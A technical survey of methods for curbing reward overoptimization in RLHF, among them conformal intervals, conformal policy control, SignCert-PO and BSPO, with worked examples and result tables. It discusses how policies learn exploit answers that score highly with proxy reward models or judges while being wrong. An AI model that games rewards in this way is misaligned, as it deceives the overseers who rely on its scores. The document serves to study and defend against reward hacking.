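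When the calibration answers come from the reference policy, w is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which an engineer can compute exactly, but a large w can make the interval infinite. If 99 calibration weights average 1 and α is 0.1, any new answer with a weight above 11 has more than a tenth of the total weight, and its interval is infinite. At a KL divergence of 6 nats, the average log-ratio of the policy's answers is 6, which corresponds to a weight of about 400. A finite interval for such an answer requires about 3,600 labeled answers, and at 10 nats about 200,000.

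An infinite interval still has a use, because a rule based on its lower end would reject the answer. But that rule then limits how far the policy may raise an answer's probability, regardless of the answer's score, and an engineer could calibrate that limit directly.

Lee and colleagues make the weights manageable by reducing each answer to a few features, which in the main experiment come from a language-model judge. They train a classifier to distinguish calibration answers from the current policy's answers using these features, and compute the weights from its output. They update the weights at every training step without new labels. In the toy task they also cap the largest weights for numerical stability. This gives up the exact guarantee, but measured coverage stayed above 90%.

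The reduction to features requires the strong assumption that answers with the same features have the same distribution of true rewards before and after training. Reward hacking can violate this assumption. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge describes in the same way as correct ones, the features and weights don't change, and the intervals remain too narrow or in the wrong place.

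### Adjusting α during training

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, doesn't need to know how the answers have changed. After each interval it checks whether the true value was inside, and adjusts the working error rate αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and each hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one interval in ten misses.

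The long-run miss rate approaches α for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chooses. With these settings and a starting value of α, the miss rate is within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 labels and within 1 point after 10,000. The guarantee is weak, since a method that gave infinite intervals nine times in ten and empty ones otherwise would also satisfy it.

The main drawback is that every adjustment needs a true reward for one of the policy's current answers. An engineer with a steady supply of such labels can also use them to measure whether true reward is still rising, which is more relevant than whether the intervals have the right coverage.

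### Conformal thresholds for disagreement, preferences and updates

Tian and colleagues use a conformal threshold to detect suspicious scores. They score each answer twice, for example by converting it into the reward model's input in two ways. On trusted answers, they measure how much the first score typically exceeds the second, and set a threshold by the usual rule. If an answer's discrepancy exceeds the threshold by e on a standardized scale, the answer gets the weight exp(−a · e), which affects both the group's average and the answer's own advantage.

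The method guarantees that an honest answer loses weight with probability at most α, plus an allowance for drift. This limits false alarms, which protects against too much pessimism, whereas a lower confidence bound is meant to protect against too little. The method isn't guaranteed to catch exploits, and an exploit that raises both scores equally leaves no discrepancy. The decay rate a is also a free choice. In a test on medical reasoning, the method raised an independent judge's score from 0.27 to 0.32, but that test used a fixed reference instead of the conformal threshold, so the result isn't evidence for the calibration.

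In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to the preference data. They build sets of answers with 50% and 80% coverage, based on how typical each answer is of the model that wrote it, and weight each preference pair according to which sets its two answers belong to. Scores from GPT-4o, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and training method, but only by 0.31 to 1.62 points. Coverage is the probability that a set contains a correct answer, so it doesn't show how reliable a comparison between two answers in the set is.

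*Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calibrates PPO-style clipping rather than the rewards. For each answer, the method computes the average ratio of its token probabilities under the current policy to those at the start of the training step. The clipping limits are quantiles of these ratios from recent steps, so that a share of about α should fall outside them. A smaller α widens the limits and so restrains the policy less, whereas with a reward interval it restrains the policy more.

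The method averaged 34.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.4% for the same algorithm with fixed limits. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, it succeeded 64% of the time, versus 53% for the best competitor. Yang and colleagues chose α = 0.1 in preliminary tests. Raising α to 0.2 lowered the mathematics average to 33.5%, and raising it to 0.4 lowered the average to 32.4%.

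They acknowledge that exchangeability doesn't follow for ratios collected during training, so their bound on the share of ratios outside the limits adds terms for drift and sampling error to α. They also don't claim to limit KL divergence or guarantee that reward improves. The limits widen when the policy has recently been changing quickly. Like the coefficient ω in the original PPO paper, they restrict each step but not the total distance from the reference policy. Both experiments used rewards that a program could check, so they don't test whether the method protects against errors in a learned reward model.

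## Conformal limits on how far the policy may move

Conformal methods can also calibrate how far the policy may move, rather than the reward. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) let the user set an acceptable rate of violations. They then use labeled answers from an older, safe policy to compute how far a new policy may raise the probability of any answer.

### Declaring a risk instead of setting a penalty

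An engineer can't predict from a KL coefficient how many false or harmful answers the trained policy will give. Prinster and colleagues describe this as a gap between a declarative goal, such as a maximum rate of false answers, and an imperative setting, such as a penalty weight. Where missing the goal does real damage, finding the right setting by trial and error is risky because it means running untested policies.

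The engineer specifies the goal directly by setting the risk tolerance α. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α = 0.1 allows a violation in one answer out of ten on average. This meaning is the same for any reward model, score scale or answer length. The engineer still has to choose α, but can base the choice on how much harm a violation does.

### The clipped policy

The method needs a loss, a safe policy and an optimized policy. The loss measures how badly an answer breaks the rules, and it must lie between 0 and a known maximum. The safe policy, π_safe, must have an average loss of at most α. It could be the current version of a product, or the reference policy in RLHF. The optimized policy, π_new, can come from any training method, with or without a KL penalty.

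A family of clipped policies connects the two:

π_c(y|x) = min{π_new(y|x), c · π_safe(y|x)} / Z(x)

Here c is the likelihood-ratio bound (β in the original paper), and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are three possible answers. A is dull but acceptable, B is a violation, and C is excellent. The safe policy gives A 90% of the time, B 5% and C 5%. The optimized policy gives A 5% of the time, B 15% and C 80%.

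| c | A | B (violation) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 (safe policy) | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.33 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| 16 (optimized policy) | 5% | 15% | 80% |

At c = 1 the policy has already moved far from the safe policy, because renormalizing raises all the probabilities again. The actual limit is that no answer becomes more than c/Z(x) times as likely as under the safe policy. At c = 1, Z(x) is 0.15, so the limit is 6.7, and B and C both rise by that factor.

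Clipping is stricter than a limit on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues constructed policies that keep KL near zero while making an extremely rare answer enormously more likely, and clipping rules these out. If the safe policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 and c/Z is 10, the clipped policy gives it at most once in 1,000, even if nobody has seen or labeled such an answer.

An engineer can sample from the clipped policy without retraining or computing Z. One way is to draw an answer from the optimized policy, accept it with probability min{1, c · π_safe/π_new}, and draw again after a rejection. Another is to draw from the safe policy instead and accept with probability min{1, π_new/(c · π_safe)}. Drawing from the safe policy takes fewer draws when c is below 1. In the example with c = 0.33, it takes 4 draws on average, compared with 12 from the optimized policy. Changing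 α changes only c, so the same two policies work for any α.

### Conformal risk control

The method for choosing c builds on *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which extends conformal prediction from missed intervals to other bounded losses. It applies when someone tunes a setting for which more caution never increases the loss on any case. Widening an interval, for example, can only turn a miss into a hit. With n calibration cases, the method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

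(sum of the n losses + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Because the loss on the new case is not yet known, the calculation uses the largest possible loss in its place. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is then at most α. Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit.

The guarantee requires the loss to be monotone, meaning that more caution never increases it. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α is. The paper restores the guarantee by replacing each case's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can be very conservative.

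A limit on the policy doesn't meet the condition. The loss of a given answer doesn't depend on c, because a false answer is false however often the policy gives it. But c changes the mix of answers, and the average loss of the mix can rise and fall. In the table above, the violation rate rises from 5% to 43%, then falls to 15%.

### The search for c

Prinster and colleagues estimate the risk of each clipped policy from the safe policy's labeled answers. In the simplest case, with one round of training, answer i gets its weight as in weighted conformal prediction:

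wᵢ = π_c(yᵢ|xᵢ) / π_safe(yᵢ|xᵢ)

With ℓᵢ for the answer's loss and ℓ_max for the largest possible loss, the adjusted risk is

(w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ + w_max · ℓ_max) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max)

The terms with w_max account for the unseen new case by giving it the largest weight any answer could have and the worst loss. The search starts at the smallest c, where the clipped policy equals the safe one. It raises c step by step, stops as soon as the adjusted risk exceeds α, and returns the last c that passed.

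Suppose an engineer has 99 answers from the safe policy, 5 of them violations, and sets α = 0.10. The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, the 94 acceptable answers always have weight 1.

| Step | Weight of each violation | Largest weight of the new case | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 1 | 1 | 6/100 = 6.0% |
| Larger c | 1.5 | 2 | 9.5/103.5 = 9.2% |
| Still larger c | 2 | 3 | 13/107 = 12.1% |

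The search stops at the last row and returns the c of the row above. Without the allowance for the new case, the last row would be 10/104, or 9.6%, and would pass. The allowance matters less with more data. With 990 answers, 50 violations and the same weights, the last row becomes 103/1,043, or 9.9%, which passes even with the allowance.

The number of labels therefore limits how far the policy can move, even if none of the labeled answers is a violation. By the same calculation as for reweighted intervals, with 99 labels and α = 0.10, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely, so the KL divergence stays below log 11, or 2.4 nats. With α = 0.01, the limit is 1, so the policy can't move at all.

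### Why the search starts with caution

An alternative is to estimate the risk at every c and take the largest c that passes. With perfect estimates, this would be better. In the example with answers A, B and C and α = 0.20, it would select the optimized policy, which has a violation rate of 15% and gives the excellent answer 80% of the time. The cautious search stops at c = 0.33, where the violation rate reaches 20%, and the policy there gives the excellent answer only 20% of the time.

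But estimates from limited data contain errors, so picking the most aggressive policy that looks safe favors policies whose risk the data understate. The same selection effect inflates the scores of best-of-N answers. Suppose 20 values of c are slightly too risky, and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes and the engineer uses a policy that is too risky. The cautious search goes too far only if the first of the 20 passes, which has a 10% chance. In practice the errors are correlated, because all the estimates use the same answers, so the difference is probably smaller.

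Starting with caution is not sufficient on its own, however. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three cases and four settings. With α = 0.10 and a largest possible loss of 0.15, the losses are:

| Setting | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Less aggressive | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Fairly cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

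Two of the cases are calibration data and the remaining one is the new case. If case 1 is new, the losses of the other two never add up to more than 0.15, so every setting passes and the search returns the most aggressive one, where case 1 has a loss of 0.15. If case 2 is new, the search returns the less aggressive setting, and if case 3 is new, it returns the fairly cautious one. The new case always has a loss of 0.15, which is 1.5 times α. The search fails because its result changes too much when a single case is replaced.

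Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows how stability gives a general guarantee. Suppose a rule for choosing a setting would control the risk if it could use the new case as well as the calibration cases. If leaving out one case hardly changes the loss, the rule still controls the risk without the new case, apart from a small excess. For arbitrary bounded losses, he takes the least cautious passing setting on a grid and proves that the expected loss exceeds α by at most a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration cases. The proof requires independent cases and a setting with no loss. For losses between 0 and 1 and a grid of 101 settings, his bound on the excess is 7.5 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.8 points with 100,000.

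*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a bound on the excess that scales as √(log m / n), where m is the number of settings. It also proves that the standard selection rule can't achieve a better rate. Both papers tune a setting that changes the loss, whereas Prinster and colleagues tune the policy.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee of Prinster and colleagues is

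average loss ≤ α + max(α, ℓ_max − α) · instability

The instability is the average relative change in the chosen c when another case replaces one of the calibration cases. If the declared risk α is 0.10, the largest loss is 1 and the instability is 5%, the bound is 0.145. To keep the bound at 0.11, the instability has to be about 1%. Prinster and colleagues don't report the instability in their experiments, but an engineer could estimate it by resampling the calibration data and repeating the search, as Angelopoulos suggests for a similar quantity.

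Theorems about non-monotone losses often require the loss to change smoothly with the setting, which an engineer usually can't check. Here only the policy has to change smoothly. Clipping ensures that it does, since raising c by 1% changes the probability of any answer by at most about 1%.

The theorem has several conditions:

- **A safe starting policy.** Its true average loss must be at most α. If even the safe policy's adjusted risk on the calibration data exceeds α, the method keeps the safe policy.
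- **Labels.** Someone has to record the loss for each calibration answer, and these answers must be separate from the training data.
- **Computable likelihoods.** The engineer needs the probability of each answer under both policies. Each policy must also be able to give every answer that the other can, which the engineer can ensure by mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimized one.
- **Stable contexts.** New prompts must come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.
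- **Exact weights.** If the calibration answers come from several rounds of training, the exact weights require a sum over every order in which the answers could have occurred.

That sum is too large to compute, so in practice Prinster and colleagues treat the earlier answers as independent draws from one mixture of all the earlier policies. They also estimate w_max as the largest weight in a sample of new answers, which can miss a rare answer with a larger weight. The theorem doesn't cover either approximation, so the evidence that they work comes from the experiments.

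As with conformal intervals, the guarantee holds only on average over prompts and calibration sets. A policy could satisfy α = 0.05 with violations in half of its answers to medical questions, if medical questions made up less than a tenth of prompts and its other answers had no violations.

### Medical answers, active learning and sequence design

The experiment closest to ordinary language-model use tests the generalized form of conformal risk control, not the limit on the policy. It uses a dataset of medical questions for which GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and GPT-4o split them into separate claims. The method removes claims below a confidence threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. This loss is not monotone in the threshold, because a higher threshold can also remove true claims.

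Prinster and colleagues tested values of α from 0.005 to 0.10, averaging over 25 random splits of the data. Searching from the most cautious threshold held the share of false claims at or below α. It also retained at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. One of these methods applied standard conformal risk control to losses made monotone, and the other gave a stricter, high-probability guarantee. The results depend on the accuracy of the true and false labels, which GPT-3.5-Turbo assigned by comparing the claims with reference answers.

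The second experiment does limit a policy. It uses active learning, in which a program chooses which data to have labeled next, usually where its predictions are least certain. Prinster and colleagues used datasets on robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending, and marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible. At α = 0.2, the clipped policy kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target while the prediction error fell. In some cases, the error ended up lower than without the limit.

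The limit started from only about ten calibration records. If ten records have equal weight, one violation gives an adjusted risk of 2/11 (18%), which passes, and two give 3/11 (27%), which fails. Having so few records makes this a demanding test of the method, but the constraint was artificial, and the researchers tied the proportion of infeasible records to α.

The third experiment is closest to RLHF because it trains a language model over many rounds. In a task that imitates protein design, a model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 symbols, and a program scores how well they contain hidden patterns. Sequences with forbidden pairs of neighboring symbols are infeasible. The safe policy learned from the results of an earlier search, and 20 rounds of DPO then improved it.

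Without the limit, more than 80% of the model's sequences soon became infeasible, even though DPO used a KL coefficient of 0.1. With the limit, the share of infeasible sequences followed α, and the scores still improved. Limits with α above 0.6 led to slightly better scores than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Prinster and colleagues call this moderate risk control, but it allows more than 60% of sequences to be infeasible. That makes sense where an infeasible sequence only wastes an evaluation, but not where it harms someone.

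### Comparison with conservative optimization

In an appendix, Prinster and colleagues compare the method with a standard form of constrained Bayesian optimization, which searches for the maximum of an unknown function while avoiding regions that a classifier predicts to be infeasible. The test function has two inputs, and the safe policy is a normal distribution that lies mostly in the feasible region but away from the maximum. They ran the standard optimizer at sampling temperatures of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, as an engineer might when tuning it, and then repeated the runs with the conformal limit at α = 0.4.

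The standard optimizer's violation rate exceeded 40% at all three temperatures. A lower temperature seemed to reduce violations slightly in the early rounds, but the optimizer didn't link the temperature to a target rate. With the conformal limit, the violation rate stayed well below 40% at every temperature, and the rewards were similar or slightly better.

This supports the claim that declaring α can replace a search over settings. It doesn't show that the method beats a well-tuned penalty, because the comparison varied only temperature, over three values, and temperature doesn't penalize distance from the safe policy. A violation rate well below α suggests the limit was stricter than necessary. The two approaches can work together, since any conservative optimizer can supply the optimized policy.

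### What is missing for language-model alignment

None of these experiments optimizes a policy against a learned preference reward. In the sequence experiment, a program computed both the scores and the violations exactly, so there was no reward model with errors to exploit. The results show that the method can limit observable violations, but not how it would deal with overoptimization.

The loss also has to be observed by people or by a reliable check. If the reward model supplies the labels, the guarantee covers only the violations that the model recognizes. Suppose 10 of 99 answers from the safe policy are violations and the reward model recognizes 5 of them. Training against it halves the probability of those 5 and triples the probability of the other 5. If the new case has a maximum weight of 3 and all other weights are 1, the adjusted risk is 5.5/109.5, or 5.0%, with the reward model's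 labels and 20.5/109.5, or 18.7%, with correct labels.

Preference labels don't fit the method well even when people provide them. If the loss is 1 whenever a labeler prefers the safe policy's answer, the safe policy has an average loss of 0.5 when compared with itself. The engineer therefore has to set α above 0.5, which guarantees only that the new policy isn't much worse than the old one. More generally, limiting violations doesn't identify where overoptimization begins. Answers can become longer and less helpful without breaking any rule, unless the loss counts these changes.

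Long answers also make the limit harder to satisfy, because the likelihood ratio of an answer is the product of the ratios of its tokens. In a 100-token answer, making every token 2.4% more likely raises the probability of the whole answer 11-fold, the most that 99 labels allow at α = 0.10. For ordinary text, an engineer would need far more labels or a proof that doesn't use the probability of the whole answer.

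## The rules compared on one problem, and their cost in good new answers

The methods described so far are hard to compare, because each comes with its own examples and experiments. A small problem that all of them can handle makes the differences clearer. Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in only four ways:

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | Mean proxy reward | Standard deviation | True reward |
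|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar good | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Familiar mediocre | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| New excellent | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| New exploit | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

The means and standard deviations come from an ensemble of reward models. The two new answers are equally rare and have the same score and uncertainty. They differ only in true reward, which the engineer can't see.

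### The rules applied to the four answers

With a KL penalty, each answer's share is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). At β = 1, the products for the four answers are 1.63, 0.63, 0.07 and 0.07, so each new answer gets about 3%. At β = 0.25, they are 32.8, 2.8, 29.8 and 29.8, so each new answer gets 31%.

A lower confidence bound gives the new answers 2.0 − 0.8k and the familiar good answer 1.0 − 0.2k. Both new answers therefore win if k is below 1.67, and neither wins if it is above. Here are these and some of the other rules:

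| Rule | Familiar good | Familiar mediocre | Each new answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 38% | 1% | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 68% | 26% | 3% | 0.85 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.6 | 69% | 19% | 6% | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 34% | 3% | 31% | 0.73 |
| Highest lower bound, k = 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Highest lower bound, k = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
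| β = 0.25 and λ = 1/(2β) | 91% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.96 |
| Chi-squared penalty, κ = 0.25 | 89% | 0% | 5.5% | 0.96 |
| Best-of-N at its measured peak, N = 4 | 90% | 2% | 4% | 0.96 |
| Conformal limit of 5% on exploits | 83% | 7% | 5% | 0.92 |

(The last row starts from the policy with β = 0.25 and assumes perfect estimates of the risk.)

Conformal intervals scaled by the standard deviation act like the lower confidence bound. If the calibration errors are normal, the new answers narrowly win at α = 0.1, where k is 1.645, and the familiar good answer wins at α = 0.05, where k is 1.96.

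Lowering β normally makes new answers more common, but under the formula λ = 1/(2β) it also raises λ, which makes them rarer. The second effect is larger here, so when β falls from 1 to 0.25, each new answer's share falls from 2.3% to 0.7%.

In every row, the excellent answer and the exploit have the same share, and they would at any settings. The rules use only an answer's score, uncertainty and rarity, so they treat two answers alike if they match on all three, as these two do. The conformal limit and the measured peak also use true-reward labels, but only to choose one number, which then applies to both answers. Changing the strength of pessimism can therefore only raise or lower both shares together.

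The new answers average 0.6, so the best policy that treats them alike always gives the familiar good answer and earns 1.0. A policy that could tell them apart would earn 2.2.

Refusing both is not always right, though. If a share g of such new, high-scoring answers were excellent and the rest were exploits, their average true reward would be 2.2g − 1.0(1 − g), which exceeds 1.0 when g is above 62.5%. The best strength is then one that leads to accepting all of them instead of refusing all of them. This threshold is higher when the exploits are worse. If an exploit had a true reward of −1,000, accepting new answers would be better only if more than 99.88% of them were excellent.

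### What true-reward labels would change

Suppose the engineer has people rate some answers and uses the ratings only to set the strength of pessimism. The ratings show that new answers average 0.6, so the engineer should refuse them. Doing so prevents a loss but also rejects the excellent answer.

The ratings are much more useful if they correct the scores. With proxy rewards of 2.2 for the excellent answer and −1.0 for the exploit, the KL-penalized policy at β = 0.25 gives the excellent answer 65% of the time and the exploit almost never. Its average true reward rises from 0.73 to 1.77 at the same β. Lowering β is now also safe, and at β = 0.1 the policy's average true reward is nearly 2.2.

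As with HedgeTune, people should rate mostly high-scoring answers. A hundred answers from the reference policy include both new answers only 40% of the time, while ten from the policy with β = 0.25 include both 95% of the time. Real answers rarely repeat word for word, so rating one exploit helps only if the reward model learns to recognize others like it.

### The six methods side by side

| Method | Input | Output | Guarantee and its conditions | True-reward labels | Still chosen by hand |
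|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed or adaptive | proxy, reference policy | β, or the β that holds a target KL | KL is at most the gain in proxy reward divided by β; nothing about true reward | only for tuning | β or the target KL |
| Tuned disagreement penalty | several reward models | a markdown for each answer | none | for tuning, on optimized answers | λ or k, number of models |
| Coefficients from theory | comparisons, or the size of the proxy's error | a coefficient or radius | bounded shortfall from a good policy, if the model of rewards and its constants are right | for measuring the proxy's error | unknown constants, which policy to match |
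| Measured overoptimization point | proxy and true rewards at several strengths | a threshold, N or checkpoint | none for noisy labels; a search for a zero derivative also needs a single peak | yes, on both sides of the peak | the judge, number of labels |
| Conformal intervals | rated calibration answers | an interval for each answer | average interval coverage of 1 − α, if new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers | yes, on a numerical scale | α, measure of uncertainty |
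| Conformal limit on the policy | safe policy, optimized policy, labeled losses | likelihood-ratio bound c | average loss of at most α plus a term for instability, if the safe policy meets α, prompts are stable and weights are exact | losses instead of rewards | α, the loss, the safe policy |

Of the six rules, only the conformal limit bounds the optimized policy's actual losses by a number the user sets. It still excludes the excellent answer along with the exploit, because its guarantee covers harm but not missed improvements.

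### Restricting direction instead of distance

SignCert-PO, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), tries to get more information out of the reward model itself. GRPO makes an answer more probable if its score is above the group's mean and less probable if it is below. Ono and colleagues argue that much reward hacking happens because the proxy puts a bad answer on the wrong side of the mean. They therefore ask how small a change in the reward model would move each answer to the other side.

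The score is a weighted sum of the reward model's last-layer activations. Let A be an answer's advantage, its score minus the group's mean, and let D be the distance of its activations from the group's average activations. The smallest change in the weights that reverses the sign of A has the size

radius = |A| / D

SignCert-PO assumes that the weights could be off by as much as ε in whatever direction is worst for that answer. This gives the corrected advantage

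A − ε · D if A is positive, and A + ε · D if A is negative

For an answer above the mean, this is a lower confidence bound, with ε as the multiple k and D as the uncertainty. For an answer below the mean, it is an upper bound. If the radius is smaller than ε, the correction reverses the sign of the advantage.

Suppose a group contains each of the four answers once, so that its mean score is 1.375. Suppose also that the exploit produces unusual activations while the excellent answer doesn't. With ε = 0.4:

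| Answer | Advantage | Distance D | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar good | −0.38 | 1.1 | +0.07 |
| Familiar mediocre | −0.88 | 1.3 | −0.36 |
| New excellent | +0.63 | 1.2 | +0.15 |
| New exploit | +0.63 | 3.1 | −0.62 |

Training now discourages the exploit and still encourages the excellent answer, which none of the rules in the earlier comparison could do. But this result depends on the assumed distances. If the excellent answer had the unusual activations instead, the two new answers would swap corrected advantages, and the method would reinforce the exploit.

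Ono and colleagues say that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves, while SignCert-PO controls which directions it moves in. SignCert-PO suppresses changes for which the reward model's scoring is fragile. It needs neither an ensemble nor the reward model's training data, and it takes almost no extra time.

Like an ensemble, SignCert-PO can miss errors that the reward model has firmly learned, such as a preference for lists. But in Ono and colleagues' tests, the sign matched the gold model's more often for answers with a larger radius, so the radius carries some information about real errors.

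Little of SignCert-PO's improvement seems to come from recognizing unusual activations. When the researchers sorted answers by how much the method reduced their weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly and the distance D hardly at all. They also tested a simpler version that ignores D and moves every advantage by the same amount. In their main test on summaries, plain training reached a win rate of 21.0%, the simpler version 54.3% and SignCert-PO 60.0%. The simpler version can't separate two answers with the same score, yet it achieves 33 of the 39 percentage points of improvement. Most of the improvement probably comes from ignoring or reversing small differences in score that are mostly noise.

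### Penalizing only unsupported answers

Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) uses information about which answers the reward model was trained on. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that the strength of a KL penalty is hard to choose because the penalty also discourages answers that the reward model can score accurately.

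BSPO trains a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. A token is unsupported if this model gives it zero probability in its context. During reinforcement learning, a second model, the value function, estimates the reward that each token will lead to. BSPO replaces this estimate with the lowest possible value for unsupported tokens and keeps the usual calculation for all others.

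In theory, the policy then stops using unsupported tokens, after which the penalty no longer changes the values of supported tokens. BSPO therefore does not discourage answers inside the supported region, however far the policy moves from the reference policy. An answer can be very improbable as a whole and still consist of supported tokens.

The proxy reward model makes more errors on answers that contain unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues paired answers generated during training with answers from the initial model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs in which the trained policy's answer contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% of the other pairs.

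In the four-answer example, BSPO would solve the problem if the exploit contained an unsupported token and the other new answer didn't. It would reject both new answers if both contained one, and accept both if neither did. An engineer using BSPO has to choose a probability cutoff below which a token counts as unsupported. The theory seems to leave nothing to tune, because it counts only tokens with zero probability as unsupported, but a language model practically never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Ono and colleagues tested BSPO with cutoffs of one in ten thousand, one in a hundred thousand and one in a million.

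### A direct comparison

Ono and colleagues compared these methods with a penalty on disagreement among three reward models and with AdvPO, which optimizes against the worst rewards in a confidence region. The baseline was Dr.GRPO with a KL penalty. The policies summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset or followed instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. A gold model labeled the training pairs and judged how often the final answers beat reference answers:

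| Win rate | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Disagreement penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
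| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The largest gap by far is in the first column, where the disagreement penalty scored 6% and SignCert-PO scored 60%. With Qwen 1.5B, the disagreement penalty scored 59.6% and SignCert-PO 66.0%, and BSPO beat both. Small reward models don't explain the 6%, since an ensemble of three larger ones scored 5.9%. But the paper lists the settings tried for Dr.GRPO, BSPO and AdvPO and not those for the disagreement penalty, so the penalty's weight may have been a poor choice. Many of the figures for the larger models and for AlpacaFarm come from a single run, and Ono and colleagues had to write their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO.

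The gap also depends on when training stops. The first column shows policies after 2,000 steps, when Dr.GRPO was long past its peak. Dr.GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. An engineer who measured the peak and stopped there would get most of the improvement without the new method.

Strengthening the KL penalty didn't work as well as SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues tried six values of β from 0 to 0.2 for Dr.GRPO with Pythia 1B, and the 21.0% comes from the best of them, β = 0.01. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference policy but gave a lower peak gold reward than SignCert-PO. Although the gold reward collapsed with both methods at β = 0.001, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO at 0.005 and 0.01. SignCert-PO widens the range of usable coefficients, but the engineer still has to choose one.

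Switching the judge to a language model unrelated to the other models in the experiment lowered the win rates of the Pythia 1B policies but did not change their order. With this judge, the win rates were 3.5% for the disagreement penalty, 13.3% for Dr.GRPO and 43.7% for SignCert-PO.

More labels helped at least as much as any form of pessimism. With about five times as many comparisons for the reward model and a newly tuned β, Dr.GRPO's win rate rose from 21.0% to 63.3% with Pythia 1B, and from 66.9% to 94.5% with Qwen 1.5B. These results fit the four-answer example, where correcting the scores helped more than any change in the strength of pessimism.

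### When refusing new answers is the purpose

The comparison so far has treated refusing the excellent answer as a drawback, but Cohen and Hutter (2020) write in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty." They are concerned with advanced agents in complex environments, where designers can't list every disaster in advance. An agent that avoids doing anything for the first time also avoids the disasters that nobody thought of.

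The agent is an idealized learner that considers many possible models of the world and updates its belief in each as it observes more. The strength of its pessimism is a percentage of belief. An agent that is 95% pessimistic adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until the set holds more than 95% of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among these models is highest.

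Suppose the agent assigns a 90% chance that a new answer is worth 2.2 and a 10% chance that it is worth −1.0. At 85% pessimism, it considers only the first possibility and gives the new answer. At 95%, it considers both and gives the familiar good answer. It then forgoes 0.88 points on average, because the new answer has an expected true reward of 1.88. Someone still has to choose the percentage, but unlike λ, it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

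An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if the reward predicted by those two models exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by at least a random margin. In the four-answer example, a mentor who gives the excellent answer supplies the missing information.

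Cohen and Hutter prove three results. First, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor. Second, the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. Third, for any event within a chosen class of complexity, a high enough percentage makes it as likely as desired that the agent never causes the event for the first time, even if the designers can't describe it.

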